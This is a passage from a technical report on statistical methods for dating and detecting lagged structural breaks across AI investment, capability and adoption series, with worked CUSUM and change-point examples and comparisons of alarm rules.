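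With real data, the analyst estimates the lag and the coefficient, then tests the residuals for a break. This test is too easy to pass when each series has broken only once. A lag of three lines up the dates and a coefficient of 0.5 matches the sizes, but the analyst could find values that do this for any two breaks, related or not. Hendry and Massmann describe co-breaking as "spurious" when there are fewer distinct shifts than series, which is the case here once the analyst has lined up the dates.

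A second break provides a meaningful test of the relationship. If growth in x rises again from 4% to 7% in month 20, the relationship predicts that growth in y will rise from 2% to 3.5% in month 23. The analyst has no parameters left to adjust, so a different date or size would be evidence against the relationship.

### Bubbles that moved between markets

In the 2008 financial crisis, a change seems to have moved from one market to another. Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas argued that when the US housing bubble burst, investors moved their money into commodities and created new bubbles there. Phillips and Yu tested this in *Dating the timeline of financial bubbles during the subprime crisis* (2011) by dating each bubble separately and checking whether the dates came in the predicted order.

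Their dating method fits a simple equation again and again, each time adding one more observation:

Xₜ = μ + δXₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If δ is greater than 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, as in a bubble. The estimated start of the bubble is the first date when the evidence for δ > 1 passes a critical value, and the estimated end is when the evidence falls back below that value. A test on all the data at once found no bubble in any of the three main series, because a bubble that grows and then bursts can look like ordinary wandering over the whole period.

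The housing bubble ran from February 2002 to December 2007 and the oil bubble from March to July 2008. The gap between yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds grew explosively from 22 September 2008 to 20 April 2009. The lag from housing to oil is 73 months measured from start to start, but only three months from the end of the housing bubble to the start of the oil bubble. The three-month lag is the relevant one because, according to the theory, the collapse in housing sent money elsewhere.

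Such short lags are sensitive to the dating method. An earlier version of the paper, *Dating the Timeline of Financial Bubbles During the Subprime Crisis*, dated the housing bubble from January 2001 to July 2007. With that end date, the lag to the start of the oil bubble would be eight months instead of three.

Phillips and Yu then tested for migration, meaning that one bubble grew as the other collapsed. They took the months between the peak of δ for housing and the peak of δ for oil and fitted

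δ(oil) − 1 = β₀ + β₁ × (δ(housing) − 1) × (share of the period elapsed) + error.

A negative β₁ means that oil prices became more explosive as the housing market collapsed. The estimate was −10.46. The test statistic is this estimate divided by a × log₁₀(m), where m is the number of months in the period, here 32. The theory doesn't fix the constant a. Values of 1/3, 1 and 3 gave test statistics of −20.9, −7.0 and −2.3, all significant at the 1% level in a one-sided test, though the last only barely. The results for bonds were similar.

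Phillips and Yu warn that both sides of this equation are running estimates that often trend, so a significant result shows only an association. The bubble also spread to only some commodities. Heating oil had one at almost the same time as crude oil, but coffee, cotton, cocoa, sugar and cattle had none.

The method needs changes before it can work on AI data. The analyst has to take logarithms first, because a series that grows by a steady 10% a month has a δ of 1.1 and would count as a bubble. The migration test is harder to adapt because it tests for a collapse in the first series, whereas AI investment can keep growing while capabilities speed up. Dating each series separately is more useful, since some adoption series may never break.

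### Combining scattered turning points

Series within one group can also turn at very different times. In the US recession of 1973–75, retail sales peaked in March 1973, industrial production in June 1974 and hours worked in October 1974. NBER analysts chose November 1973 as the peak for the whole economy because several of the main series had peaked around then. Zarnowitz describes the choice as a matter of judgement.

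Stock and Watson tried to replace that judgement with statistics. An analyst can average the series and date the result, or date each series and average the dates. Official practice has moved towards dating a few broad averages, as they noted in *Indicators for Dating Business Cycles*. In a later paper, *Estimating turning points using large data sets* (Stock and Watson, 2014), they dated 270 monthly US series separately and combined them with the model

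date of a series = date for the economy + usual lag of its class + error.

On average, employment series turned 2.7 months after the economy's turning point, while production series turned 0.8 months before it, sales series 1.1 months before and income series 2.0 months before. Correcting for these leads and lags keeps the combined date from depending on how many series of each kind the analyst has. The standard errors of the combined dates were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 months, although the calculation treats the series as independent.

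The most common turning date (the mode) was more reliable than the average. At the end of the 1990–91 recession, most series turned between December 1990 and July 1991, but a smaller cluster, mainly employment series, turned in early 1992. This late cluster made the average about two months later but hardly moved the mode. For the end of the 2001 recession, widening the search window from 12 to 15 months on each side moved the average by 1.4 months and the mode by only 0.1.

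Stock and Watson also tried giving each series its own lag instead of one for its class. Many series appeared in only a few recessions, so these lags were poorly estimated, and some of the combined dates became outliers. This is a reason to estimate one lag for AI adoption as a whole instead of one for each survey and revenue series.

Even a group lag is uncertain after a single episode. Suppose ten adoption series all break within two months of each other, a year after capabilities. Their average break date looks precise, but one new regulation could have delayed all ten. Adding more series from the same episode can't separate the usual lag from that one-off delay, but observing another episode could.

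### Which models work with one or two breaks

Capabilities have one dated break, in 2024, and a possible second one after October 2025. The table compares the data the models require with the AI data available.

| Model | Data needed | Main weakness | Use for AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed-lag regression | Many more observations than lags | Learns mostly from ordinary fluctuations | Short lags only, such as from a model's release to use by existing customers |
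| Markov switching with unequal leads | Several switches in each direction | Assumes that each kind of switch always has the same lead | Too few switches to estimate it in full |
| Intertemporal co-breaking | At least two breaks in each series | One break in each series always fits | A forecast to check against the next break |
| Bubble dating and migration | Long series with explosive growth | Shows association only; looks for a collapse in the first series | The separate dating, on logged data |
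| Combined turning points | Many series per group and several episodes | Can't separate a usual lag from a one-off delay | A group's break date, not its usual lag |
| Two break dates with a prior for the lag | One break in each series | The prior strongly affects the answer | The best starting point |

The model in the last row is a cut-down version of the Markov-switching model. If a series has changed regime once and never changed back, the data can't show how long the new regime will last. The analyst can drop that part and keep two unknowns, the date T of the first break and the lag κ to the second. The probability of each lag is then

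P(κ | data) ∝ P(κ) × Σ L₁(T) × L₂(T + κ).

P(κ) is the prior probability of the lag κ. L₁ and L₂ measure how well each break date fits its own series, and the sum runs over all possible dates for the first break. This version assumes that those dates are equally likely beforehand and that the noise in the two series is independent.

The prior comes from the plan. For simplicity, suppose it is a normal distribution with a mean of 14 months, the central lag between capital spending and a released model, and a standard deviation of 10 months. Suppose also that the two break dates suggest a lag of eight months, and that both breaks are dated as precisely as the ECI's, which would give that lag a standard error of 7.3 months.

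On their own, the data give a 90% interval from −4 to 20 months. To combine them with the prior, the analyst weights each mean by one over its squared standard deviation:

(14/10² + 8/7.3²) / (1/10² + 1/7.3²) ≈ 10 months.

The new 90% interval runs from about zero to 20 months. The prior has mostly removed the negative lags, in which capabilities break first. A more confident analyst who used a prior standard deviation of five months would have estimated a lag of 12 months. With so little data, the analyst should report results for several priors, along with the estimate from the data alone.

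The prior's range can also rule out a lag, however strongly the data support it. Paap and colleagues used a range of −12 to +12 months, which would exclude the plan's central lag of 14 months. Çakmaklı and colleagues allowed up to 15 months in either direction, which would barely include it. If the most probable lag sits at the edge of the range, the analyst should widen the range and run the model again. To check which series leads, the analyst also has to give negative lags some probability.

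Even after a second episode, the typical lag would be very uncertain. Suppose the lag was 10 months the first time and 20 the second, both measured perfectly. The average is 15 months, with a standard error of five. But with only two observations, the usual 90% interval extends 6.3 standard errors each way, from −17 to 47 months. The lags planned for each link would still provide most of the useful information about the third episode.

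## What a monitor loses by requiring simultaneous breaks

With lags this uncertain, an analyst may prefer to ignore them and report a change only when inputs, capabilities and adoption all break together. Such a monitor can miss a change that is still spreading, and how badly it fails depends on how it combines the series. A coincidence rule raises an alarm only if every series shows a break within a set window, so it misses the change if the true lag is longer than the window, unless dating errors make the breaks look closer together. A CUSUM that adds up all the series as if they broke at one date raises its alarm late, and may never raise it if only half of the series break. A test on past data that assumes a single break date usually still finds the change, but with weaker evidence and at least one wrong date.

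### A window shorter than the lag

Suppose the rule requires capital spending and capabilities to break within six months of each other, and the true lag is 14 months, the central value in the plan. With exact dates, the rule would never raise an alarm. In practice, the dates are estimated. If both breaks can be dated as precisely as the ECI break, the standard error of the lag is 7.3 months, and the estimated lag falls within the six-month limit about 13% of the time.

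More precise data make the rule worse at catching this change. With a standard error of 3.9 months, the earlier figure for three years of good monthly data, the chance of catching it falls to 2%. Any alarm would also mislead the analyst, because it would suggest that the two series broke together.

The same six-month window often misses breaks that do coincide. With a standard error of 7.3 months on the gap between them, the two estimated dates of a common break fall within six months of each other only 59% of the time.

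A wider window helps with both problems but includes more unrelated breaks. With the lowest threshold in the earlier table, the chance of at least one false alarm in a series rises from 11% over six months to 59% over 44 months, the longest planned lag from capital spending to a released model.

Some software makes the user choose this window. *anomaly* (2020) describes a package for the programming language R that searches many series for anomalies, meaning temporary departures from normal behaviour. Its max_lag setting limits how far an anomaly in one series can lead or lag one in another and still count as part of the same event.

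*Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection* (Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2019) reports simulations in which the user sets this limit wrongly. The simulated anomalies lasted about 20 periods on average. In some simulations all the affected series changed together, and in others each could start up to ten periods late. The table gives the average dating error in periods for ten series, counting only anomalies that every method found.

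| True maximum lag | No lag allowed | Lag of up to 10 allowed | Lag of up to 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.09 |

Allowing for lags that didn't exist made the estimated dates much less accurate and anomalies harder to detect. When lags did exist, setting the maximum lag too high harmed detection less than setting it too low. An analyst with good reason to expect lags, as in AI, should therefore choose the higher maximum when in doubt.

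The evidence required also grows slowly as the window gets longer. To control false positives, Fisch and colleagues require extra evidence from each series when they allow lags of up to w periods. The extra amount is roughly log(w + 1) in units of the log-likelihood ratio, or 1.9 for six months and 3.8 for 44 months. A monthly series with a break of d = 1 provides 0.5 a month on average, so widening the window from six months to 44 requires less than four months of additional evidence per series. Their penalty applies to a search through past data, so this is only a rough guide for a live monitor.

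### Why a common-date CUSUM stalls

A common-date CUSUM has no window. It applies the usual CUSUM rule to the summed log-likelihood ratios of all the series. Suppose it covers L series that are equally informative, each with a break of size d, and that m of them have broken so far. Each broken series adds d²/2 per period on average and each of the others subtracts d²/2, so the drift of the total is

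m·d²/2 − (L − m)·d²/2 = (2m − L)·d²/2.

The total drifts upward only once more than half of the series have broken. With three series, the drift is −d²/2 after one break, +d²/2 after two and 3d²/2 after all three. With two series, the drift after one break is zero, so the total can reach the threshold only through random fluctuation.

The number of series in each group therefore affects when the monitor raises an alarm. If a monitor has two input series, three capability series and five adoption series, a change that has reached every input and capability series has broken five of the ten, and the drift is still zero. An analyst who added the extra adoption surveys to gather more evidence would have delayed the alarm until some of those surveys broke too.

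A large enough break in the first series can raise the total score even while the unbroken series lower it. The scores assume a break of size d, but if the real break in the first series has size μ, that series adds d·μ − d²/2 per period on average. The total then tends to rise if μ is greater than L·d/2, where L is the number of series. With three series, the first break has to be more than 1.5 times the assumed size. This could happen with AI inputs, since a large break in compute growth should produce a much smaller one in capabilities. But break sizes are measured relative to each series' noise, and capital spending can be noisy too, which would make its break smaller on this scale.

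### Three breaks, four quarters apart

This example shows how much time each design loses. Inputs break in quarter 0, capabilities in quarter 4 and adoption in quarter 8, all with d = 1. Every test uses a threshold of 5, and the calculation ignores noise, so each series adds or subtracts exactly 0.5 per quarter.

If all three series had broken in quarter 0, the common-date CUSUM would have risen by 1.5 per quarter and reached 5 after about 3.3 quarters. With staggered breaks, it stays at zero for the first four quarters, because capabilities and adoption outweigh inputs. It then rises by 0.5 per quarter to reach 2 in quarter 8, and by 1.5 per quarter after that, which triggers the alarm in quarter 10.

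An ordinary CUSUM on inputs alone also takes 10 quarters (5 / 0.5), so the common-date CUSUM uses three times as much data without detecting the change any sooner.

A test given the lags does better because it counts each series only from the quarter when it is due to break. Inputs add 2 to the total by quarter 4. Inputs and capabilities together then add 1 per quarter, so the total reaches 5 in quarter 7.

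With a two-quarter window, the coincidence rule never raises an alarm. Separate CUSUMs on the three series raise alarms in quarters 10, 14 and 18, and no two of these are close enough together. Any rule that requires every series to break has to wait for the slowest one, so with an eight-quarter window the coincidence rule reports the change in quarter 18, when the alarm for adoption occurs.

The next table repeats the calculation for other lags. In each row, the lag from inputs to capabilities equals the lag from capabilities to adoption, and alarm times are measured from the break in inputs.

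| Lag between successive breaks (quarters) | Common-date CUSUM | Test that knows the lags | Inputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

The common-date CUSUM raises the alarm earlier than monitoring inputs alone when the lags are under four quarters, and later when they are longer. Monitoring with known lags never raises the alarm later than monitoring inputs alone, but it has no advantage at lags of 10 quarters, because inputs have already set off the alarm before the evidence from capabilities arrives.

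Noise would change these figures. The combined sum of three series is noisier than the sum for one, so it would sometimes be well above zero when capabilities broke, and the alarm would then come before quarter 10. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 5 also differs somewhat between the tests.

The best way to use known lags depends on how long they are. *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019) proposes estimating the delays between seismic sensors, compensating for them and then combining the signals much as if the change had been simultaneous. An AI analyst could similarly delay the inputs data by eight quarters and the capabilities data by four, so that all three breaks line up in quarter 8. But the alarm would come 3.3 quarters after that, in quarter 11.3, which is later than if the analyst had watched inputs alone.

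The seismic paper recommends combining sensors when the delays are fairly short and the signal is weak. The same conditions apply to AI series. In monthly data where capabilities break 14 months after capital spending, a monitor that uses spending alone raises an alarm after 10 months if d = 1, before capabilities have broken. If d = 0.5, it takes 40 months, compared with 34 for a common-date CUSUM and 27 for a test that is given the lag. Capabilities data therefore help confirm a faint change in spending but arrive too late to speed up the alarm for an obvious one.

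### What a test on past data loses

A test run on a finished sample loses less, because the sample includes the later breaks as well as the first. Suppose two series each have 100 observations and a noise variance of 1. Both jump by one unit, one 40% of the way through the sample and the other 60%. If we again ignore noise, the evidence for a break is the amount by which including it reduces the squared error.

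Fitting a separate break date to each series reduces the squared error by 24 per series, or 48 in total. A single date at 40% gives the full 24 for the series that broke there but only 10.7 for the other. The total is 34.7, or 72% of the evidence that separate dates give. A single date at 60% gives the same total, while one halfway between the breaks gives only 32. As in the earlier ten-period example, the best single date is one of the true break dates, so here it misses the other series' break by 20 observations.

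Keeping 72% of the evidence has the same effect as shrinking both jumps by 15%, which could hide a faint break but not a large one. The share of evidence kept falls as the breaks move apart, to 59% for breaks at 30% and 70% of the sample. With two equally strong breaks it can't fall below half, because the test can always use the break date of one series and ignore the other.

The common-date CUSUM does worse because it assumes a break of size d in every series, so normal readings from a series that hasn't broken count as evidence against any break at all. The retrospective test estimates the size of each break, so it can estimate a size near zero for that series and keep the evidence from the rest. However, its critical value rises with each added series.

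### When the lag is random

The analyst usually knows something about the lag but not its exact length. Raghavan and Veeravalli worked out how to use such knowledge. In their model, a change starts in series A with probability ρ in each period and then passes to series B with a fixed probability r in each period, so the average lag is (1 − r)/r periods. They assume the analyst knows both probabilities and the distribution of the data before and after a break.

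The test keeps two running numbers. The number a measures the evidence that only A has broken, and b measures the evidence that both have. Each one is the probability of its state divided by the probability that nothing has broken, then divided again by ρ. Let R_A be the likelihood ratio of the newest reading from A, the quantity whose logarithm a CUSUM adds up, and R_B the same for series B. The updates are

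new a = (1 − r)/(1 − ρ) × R_A × (1 + a)

new b = 1/(1 − ρ) × R_A × R_B × (r + r·a + b).

In the first update, the 1 covers a change that began in A this period, and a covers one that began earlier and hasn't spread. In the second, r covers a change that hit both series this period, r·a covers one that has just spread to B, and b covers one that had already spread. B's readings affect only b. A run of normal readings from B therefore reduces the evidence that both series have broken without changing the evidence about A, which a common-date CUSUM can't do.

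The monitor raises an alarm when log(a + b) reaches log(1/(ρα)), which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. Raghavan and Veeravalli prove that the best rule approaches a simple threshold of this kind as changes become rare. The two simpler tests are special cases. If r = 1, a is always zero and the test assumes a common break date. If r = 0, b is always zero and the test uses only A.

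An example without noise shows the difference. Let ρ = 1%, r = 10%, d = 1 and α = 5%. The alarm then comes when a + b reaches 2,000. The table gives the number of readings after A breaks.

| When B breaks | Random-lag test | Common-date test | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with A | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Nine periods after A | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Never | 15 | 302 | 13 |

The random-lag test is never much slower than the best of the three. Assuming a common date shortens the detection delay by one period when the assumption is right, but lengthens it by two when B breaks after the average lag. A test that assumes a common date fails when B never breaks, because the readings from A and B then cancel out exactly. Its alarm after 302 periods comes entirely from the prior assumption that a change must eventually happen.

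Raghavan and Veeravalli simulated two noisy series with ρ = 0.001, r = 0.1 and the equivalent of d = 1. At a false-alarm probability of around 0.001, the random-lag test had an average delay at least four periods shorter than the simpler tests. In a second simulation, a change spread through five series with average lags of 9, 4, 1 and 0.4 periods. Their theory guaranteed that at least two would speed up detection when false alarms were very rare, and in the simulation more than two did.

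They then varied ρ and r with two series and somewhat larger breaks. The extra delay from wrongly assuming a common date did not depend on ρ and grew roughly in proportion to 1/r. The proportionality can't be exact, because when r = 1 the assumption is correct and there is no extra delay. Since the average lag is 1/r − 1, the extra delay grows roughly in line with the lag.

They also describe the benefit of adding B to A as proportional to r/ρ, so B helps less when the lag is long. The dependence on ρ can only be approximate. By their own formula for very rare false alarms, the average delay with L series is

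(log(1/ρ) + log(1/α)) / (L·d²/2 + |log(1 − ρ)|).

Making a change ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the numerator and can't multiply the benefit by ten.

The formula also predicts a larger benefit from a second series than the simulations showed. With d = 1.2, ρ = 0.001 and α = 0.0001, it gives an average delay of 22 periods for one series and 11 for two. But when both ρ and r were small, the simulated random-lag test gained little or nothing from B as false alarms became rarer. If r is 0.01, for example, B breaks 99 periods after A on average, and A alone would usually have raised the alarm by then. The formula describes a monitor whose limits on false alarms are so strict that it still hasn't raised an alarm when B breaks, and few analysts would wait that long.

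Kurt and Wang found the same pattern with three series and average lags from about 0.1 to 99 periods. The common-date test did better with shorter lags, and the test on the first series alone did better with longer ones. A test that used the known order of the series always did best. *Quickest Change Point Detection and Identification Across a Generic Sensor Array* (2013), by Li, Lai and Cui, extended the model to cases where the analyst doesn't know which series will break first.

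The model's one clear weakness for AI is that it assumes a fixed chance of spreading in each period, which always makes zero the most likely lag. With an average lag of 14 months, it gives a 19% chance to lags under three months, although the plan sets a minimum of three. Normal capabilities readings in the first months after a break in spending would therefore count as evidence that the change is failing to spread, even though such readings are expected under the plan.

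A more flexible model could fix this. In *Network Modeling of Asynchronous Change-Points in Multivariate Time Series*, McKee and Kalli (2025) let a break in one series temporarily raise the probability of a break in another. They designed the model for earthquakes and epileptic seizures, where delays are short, so the increase in probability is largest immediately after the first break and then fades. They note that a curve with a later peak could represent longer delays. For AI, the analyst could use a curve that is zero for the first three months and peaks at 14 months. Their method also estimates which series lead which, but it would need far more breaks than AI series have had so far.

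### The case for requiring a joint break

Requiring a joint break speeds up detection if the breaks do coincide, because the monitor can pool the series. Raghavan and Veeravalli show that the gain grows in proportion to the number of series when false alarms are rare. Pooling could help with several benchmarks that all respond to the same new model, since a common date is a reasonable assumption for them even if inputs and adoption break at other times.

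A coincidence rule also allows lower thresholds, an advantage that the three-series example left out. Suppose each of three independent series gives a false alarm once in 50 periods. All three would give false alarms within six periods of each other about once in 1,160 periods (the rate is roughly 3 × 6² / 50³). In the earlier table, a single CUSUM with about that rate of false alarms takes about 10.5 periods to detect a break of d = 1, while each of the three low-threshold CUSUMs takes only 4.8 on average. The rule has to wait for the slowest of the three, but it can still detect a common break faster than a single CUSUM. If the true lag is 14 months, however, lower thresholds make all three alarms earlier but no closer together.

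The best argument for requiring a joint break is that it protects against a faulty series. Changing what a series measures can create a false break, as in the earlier example of a switch from raw computing power to agent capacity. A monitor that reports the first break in any series would report this false break, while one that requires simultaneous breaks would ignore it, however large, as long as the other series stayed on trend.

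A common-date CUSUM protects less well against a fault in one series. With three series, a fault in one starts to push the total up once it exceeds 1.5 times the planned break. A fault three times the planned size raises the total by 1.5 per period, as fast as a real break in all three series. If the first break is small enough for the other two series to cancel out, the CUSUM raises no alarm, whether the break is a data error or the start of a real change that will reach the other series a year later.

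## Running a monitor when the order and lags are uncertain

An analyst who doesn't trust the expected lags can still watch several series at once, as long as a series on its old trend can't cancel out the signal from one that has broken. Several rules prevent this, and they differ mainly in how much the analyst has to know beforehand.

### Alarm on the first series to cross

The simplest rule is to run a separate CUSUM on each series and raise an alarm when any of them passes its threshold. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor analysed this rule in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008), for sensors whose signals change at different, unknown times. The analyst has to know the expected size of each break, but not the order, the lags or whether the change will spread.

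Three independent CUSUMs produce about three times as many false alarms as one, so a monitor that allows one false alarm in 200 periods has to limit each series to one in 600. With d = 1, this raises the threshold from 3.5 to about 4.6 and the average detection delay from 7.4 to 9.5 periods. Hadjiliadis and colleagues prove that, when false alarms are rare, the rule's worst-case delay is at most 2·log(N)/d² periods longer than that of the best possible rule for N series, or 2.2 periods here.

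The worst case is a change that reaches only one series. When more than one series breaks, the rule ignores some of the evidence because it never combines the series, so two CUSUMs just below the threshold raise no alarm.

The proof assumes that all breaks have the same size. For unequal breaks, Hadjiliadis and colleagues suggest setting thresholds so that the average delay is the same whichever series breaks, but this would suit AI data poorly. For example, if a monitor covers inputs with a break size of d = 1 and adoption with d = 0.5, the equal delay would be about 19 periods. Allowing each series half of the false alarms instead gives a delay of about 9 periods for inputs and 24 for adoption. This equal split of false alarms is better when inputs will probably break first.

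### Adding separate CUSUMs together

A rule that the statistician Yajun Mei proposed in 2010 combines evidence without assuming a shared break date. It raises an alarm when

W₁ + W₂ + W₃ ≥ b,

where each W is the CUSUM of one series and b is the threshold. Each CUSUM resets at zero separately, so an unbroken series can't pull the total down as it does in the common-date CUSUM. In the earlier noise-free example with breaks four quarters apart, the sum has reached 2 when capabilities break, while the common-date CUSUM is still at zero.

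Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, report that the rule works well when series break at different times. Like the first-crossing rule, it needs only the expected break sizes. Its weakness is noise from series that haven't broken. With d = 1, each of their CUSUMs averages about 0.5, and several can peak by chance at the same time. Kurt and Wang describe a variant that counts only the CUSUMs above a set level.

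### Following the change through stages

An analyst who knows the order but not the lags can do better. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies changes that pass through temporary stages before the data settle, as happens when a line fails in a power grid. To use its test, the analyst must know the distribution of the data in each stage, but doesn't need to know how long any stage lasts.

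For AI, the stages could be a break in inputs only, then in inputs and capabilities, then in all three groups. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the latest log-likelihood ratios for inputs, capabilities and adoption. The test keeps one running total per stage:

new V₁ = max(0, V₁) + ℓ₁

new V₂ = max(0, V₁, V₂) + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂

new V₃ = max(0, V₁, V₂, V₃) + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃.

The test raises an alarm when the largest total passes the threshold. V₂ can start from V₁, so evidence collected while only inputs had broken carries over into the second stage. A stage can also last zero periods, which covers common breaks. In the four-quarter example with a threshold of 5, V₁ is 2 when capabilities break and V₂ then rises by 1 per quarter, so the alarm comes in quarter 7. The test with known lags took just as long. The flexible test allows for more possible histories, so it needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false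 alarms.

Stages can also differ in direction. In one simulation, Zou and colleagues used a mean that first rises by 0.3 standard deviations and then falls to 0.3 below its original level. Productivity might fall first and then rise if it follows a J-curve, and in a staged test the initial dip could count as evidence of a change.

With some combinations of stages, every reading favours at least one stage, so the largest total never returns to zero and the simple formula for the threshold fails. A weighted version of the test avoids this by subtracting a small penalty, −log(1 − ρ), for each period in a temporary stage and a larger one, −log ρ, for each move to the next stage. With a threshold of b, the average time between false alarms is then at least eᵇ/2 periods, so a threshold of 6.0 guarantees an average of at least 200.

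The guarantee delays detection considerably in short series. With ρ = 5%, each move subtracts 3 points, which is the evidence one series provides in six quarters when d = 1. In the four-quarter example, the alarm would come in quarter 12. A threshold found by simulation for the unweighted test should cause less delay.

Both versions depend on having the order of the breaks right. If better algorithms raise capabilities before the trend in inputs breaks, normal input readings cancel the evidence from capabilities in V₂, so V₂ has no upward drift.

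### Tracking all six orders

With three series there are only six possible orders, so an analyst can track them all. Kurt and Wang do this with the random-lag test of Raghavan and Veeravalli, which assumes a fixed chance of spreading in each period. They propose three versions:

- One test per order, with an alarm when any of the six passes its threshold.
- One test that treats the six orders as equally likely and averages over them.
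- One test that re-estimates the order each period. It ranks the series whose separate CUSUMs exceed a set level, from highest to lowest, and puts the rest in random order.

The third version needs to track only one order at a time, which matters with many series because ten series can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. If the level it uses for ranking is too low, the test favours series that stand out only by chance, and if it is too high, the test takes too long to identify the order.

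Kurt and Wang simulated three series with d = 1 and a 1% chance per period that a change begins. At the same probability of a false alarm, the version with six separate tests generally had the shortest delay of the three versions. The estimated-order version did comparably well with much less computation. As the lags got shorter, all three versions came closer to the test that was given the order. They clearly beat the common-date test at long lags and a test on the first series alone at short lags.

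With these settings, their proof that six separate tests are nearly optimal applies only when the average lag is less than half a period, although the simulations suggest that the method also works for longer lags. They keep Raghavan and Veeravalli's threshold, which limits each test's false-alarm probability to α, but the probability that at least one of the six raises a false alarm could be as high as 6α. Adding log 6, or 1.8, to the threshold brings the overall limit back to α. This increase is probably larger than necessary, because the six tests share most of their data.

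Kurt and Wang also found that reducing each series' latest reading to a yes or no for whether it exceeds the best cut-off (0.79 standard deviations in this case) keeps 64% of the evidence. An analyst who records each release only as "above trend" or "not above trend" keeps a similar share.

Their model assumes the change reaches the series one by one along a single path. Li and colleagues place the sensors in a line and let a change start at any of them and spread both ways, at different speeds. This fits AI rather well, since a change that starts in capabilities could move forward to adoption and also back to inputs, because better models attract investment. When their test raises an alarm, it also identifies the sensor where the change most probably began. They choose the alarm time to balance delay against false alarms and the risk of identifying the wrong sensor.

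Some recent work deals with much larger collections of series. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) gives each series its own break date and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged series that haven't broken. It also lets series join and leave, which would suit a set of benchmarks that grows as old tests become too easy. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 series. The methods designed for changes in a few series were fastest when only one had broken, but lost that advantage as more series broke.

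### The rules at an equal false-alarm rate

The next table compares four rules on the same three quarterly series, with d = 1 and independent noise. Each rule produces one false alarm in about 200 quarters, which gives an 18% chance of at least one in ten years. Delays are the average number of quarters from the first break, which is in inputs. A gap is the lag between one break and the next.

| Rule | Threshold | Common break | Four-quarter gaps | Eight-quarter gaps | Only inputs break |
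|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| First to cross | 4.6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of separate CUSUMs | about 6.7 | 4–5 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 10–12 |
| Common-date CUSUM | 3.7 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 23 |

These figures include noise but vary in accuracy. Siegmund's approximation, which also produced the earlier table of delays, gives every threshold in the table except the one for the sum of CUSUMs. It also gives the delays for inputs alone and those of the common-date CUSUM in the first and last cases. The common-date CUSUM's two delays for staggered breaks come from a numerical calculation on a coarse grid. The first-crossing delays assume that the time to an alarm follows a log-normal distribution. The row for the sum of separate CUSUMs is a rough estimate, so it is given as ranges. The staged test and the six-order tests are missing because no simple formula gives their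 thresholds.

The common-date CUSUM handles staggered breaks better here than it did without noise, because its threshold is lower and chance fluctuations often leave its total above zero when capabilities break. With four-quarter gaps, the choice of rule makes almost no difference. The rules differ most when the change never spreads. In that case, the common-date CUSUM takes more than twice as long as the first-crossing rule to detect it.

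Watching inputs alone looks best in three of the four cases only because inputs break first in all of them. If a change starts with better algorithms and never reaches inputs, this rule raises only false alarms, while the other three rules have the same delays whichever series breaks first. Guarding against this possibility adds about two quarters to the detection delay. The first-crossing rule also identifies the series that broke, so it is a good basis for a graded alarm.

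### Setting up the monitor

The analyst standardises each series as for a single CUSUM, removing any predictable carry-over. The baseline needs more care than it usually gets, because with 20 quarters of history the standard error of average growth is 0.22 standard deviations. If the estimate is that much too low, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 600 quarters produces one in about 130.

**Choosing the lag range and rule.** The analyst takes the lag range from the plan. If the analyst is confident of the order, the staged test makes the best use of it. If not, the first-crossing rule or the sum of separate CUSUMs is simpler than tracking all six possible orders, and neither assumes that every series will eventually break.

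**Find the threshold by simulation.** The simulated series should have no break and should share as much noise as the real ones do.

```
repeat 5,000 times:
    draw a 20-quarter baseline and estimate its mean and spread
    draw 40 more quarters of correlated noise, with no break
    run the rule and record whether it raises an alarm
adjust the threshold until 18% of runs raise one
```

Halme and Koivunen also set thresholds by simulation, but they target an average time between false alarms. That average is hard to use when the simulation includes baseline errors, because a few runs with too high a baseline last an extremely long time and inflate it. With 5,000 runs, the standard error of the 18% figure is about half a percentage point.

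Shared noise affects the rules very differently. If all three series had identical noise, the extreme case, the thresholds in the table would give one false alarm every 600 quarters for the first-crossing rule, every 50 for the sum of separate CUSUMs and every 15 for the common-date CUSUM. When noise is shared, the last two rules therefore give false alarms much more often than thresholds that assume independence would suggest.

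Halme and Koivunen note that analysts can often remove the correlation by transforming the data, which they call whitening. This suits the staged test, which models all the series jointly, but with separate CUSUMs it can make a break in one series look like a change in another. Suppose the noise in inputs and capabilities has a correlation of 0.5. The transformed capabilities series is (capabilities − 0.5 × inputs)/√0.75. If inputs break upward by one standard deviation and capabilities don't change, this series falls by 0.58. Separate CUSUMs should therefore use the original series, with thresholds that allow for the correlation.

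**Checking the delays.** The analyst then adds breaks to the simulated series. One set of runs should have a common break, others staggered breaks at the shortest, central and longest planned lags, and the last a break in one series only. The slow cases matter as well as the average, because with a single break, the first-crossing rule would take 16 quarters or more to detect it in roughly one run in ten.

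### A graded alarm

A graded alarm can respond to a break in inputs with an intermediate state, whereas an on/off monitor has to treat it as either the full change or nothing.

| State | What triggers it | What the analyst publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One series passes its threshold | The estimated break date, the series expected to break next and the dates to expect it |
| Alarm | The next series passes its threshold within its window | The estimated lag and a new window for the third series |
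| Lapsed watch | The window ends with no second break | The first break still stands, with no sign that it has spread |

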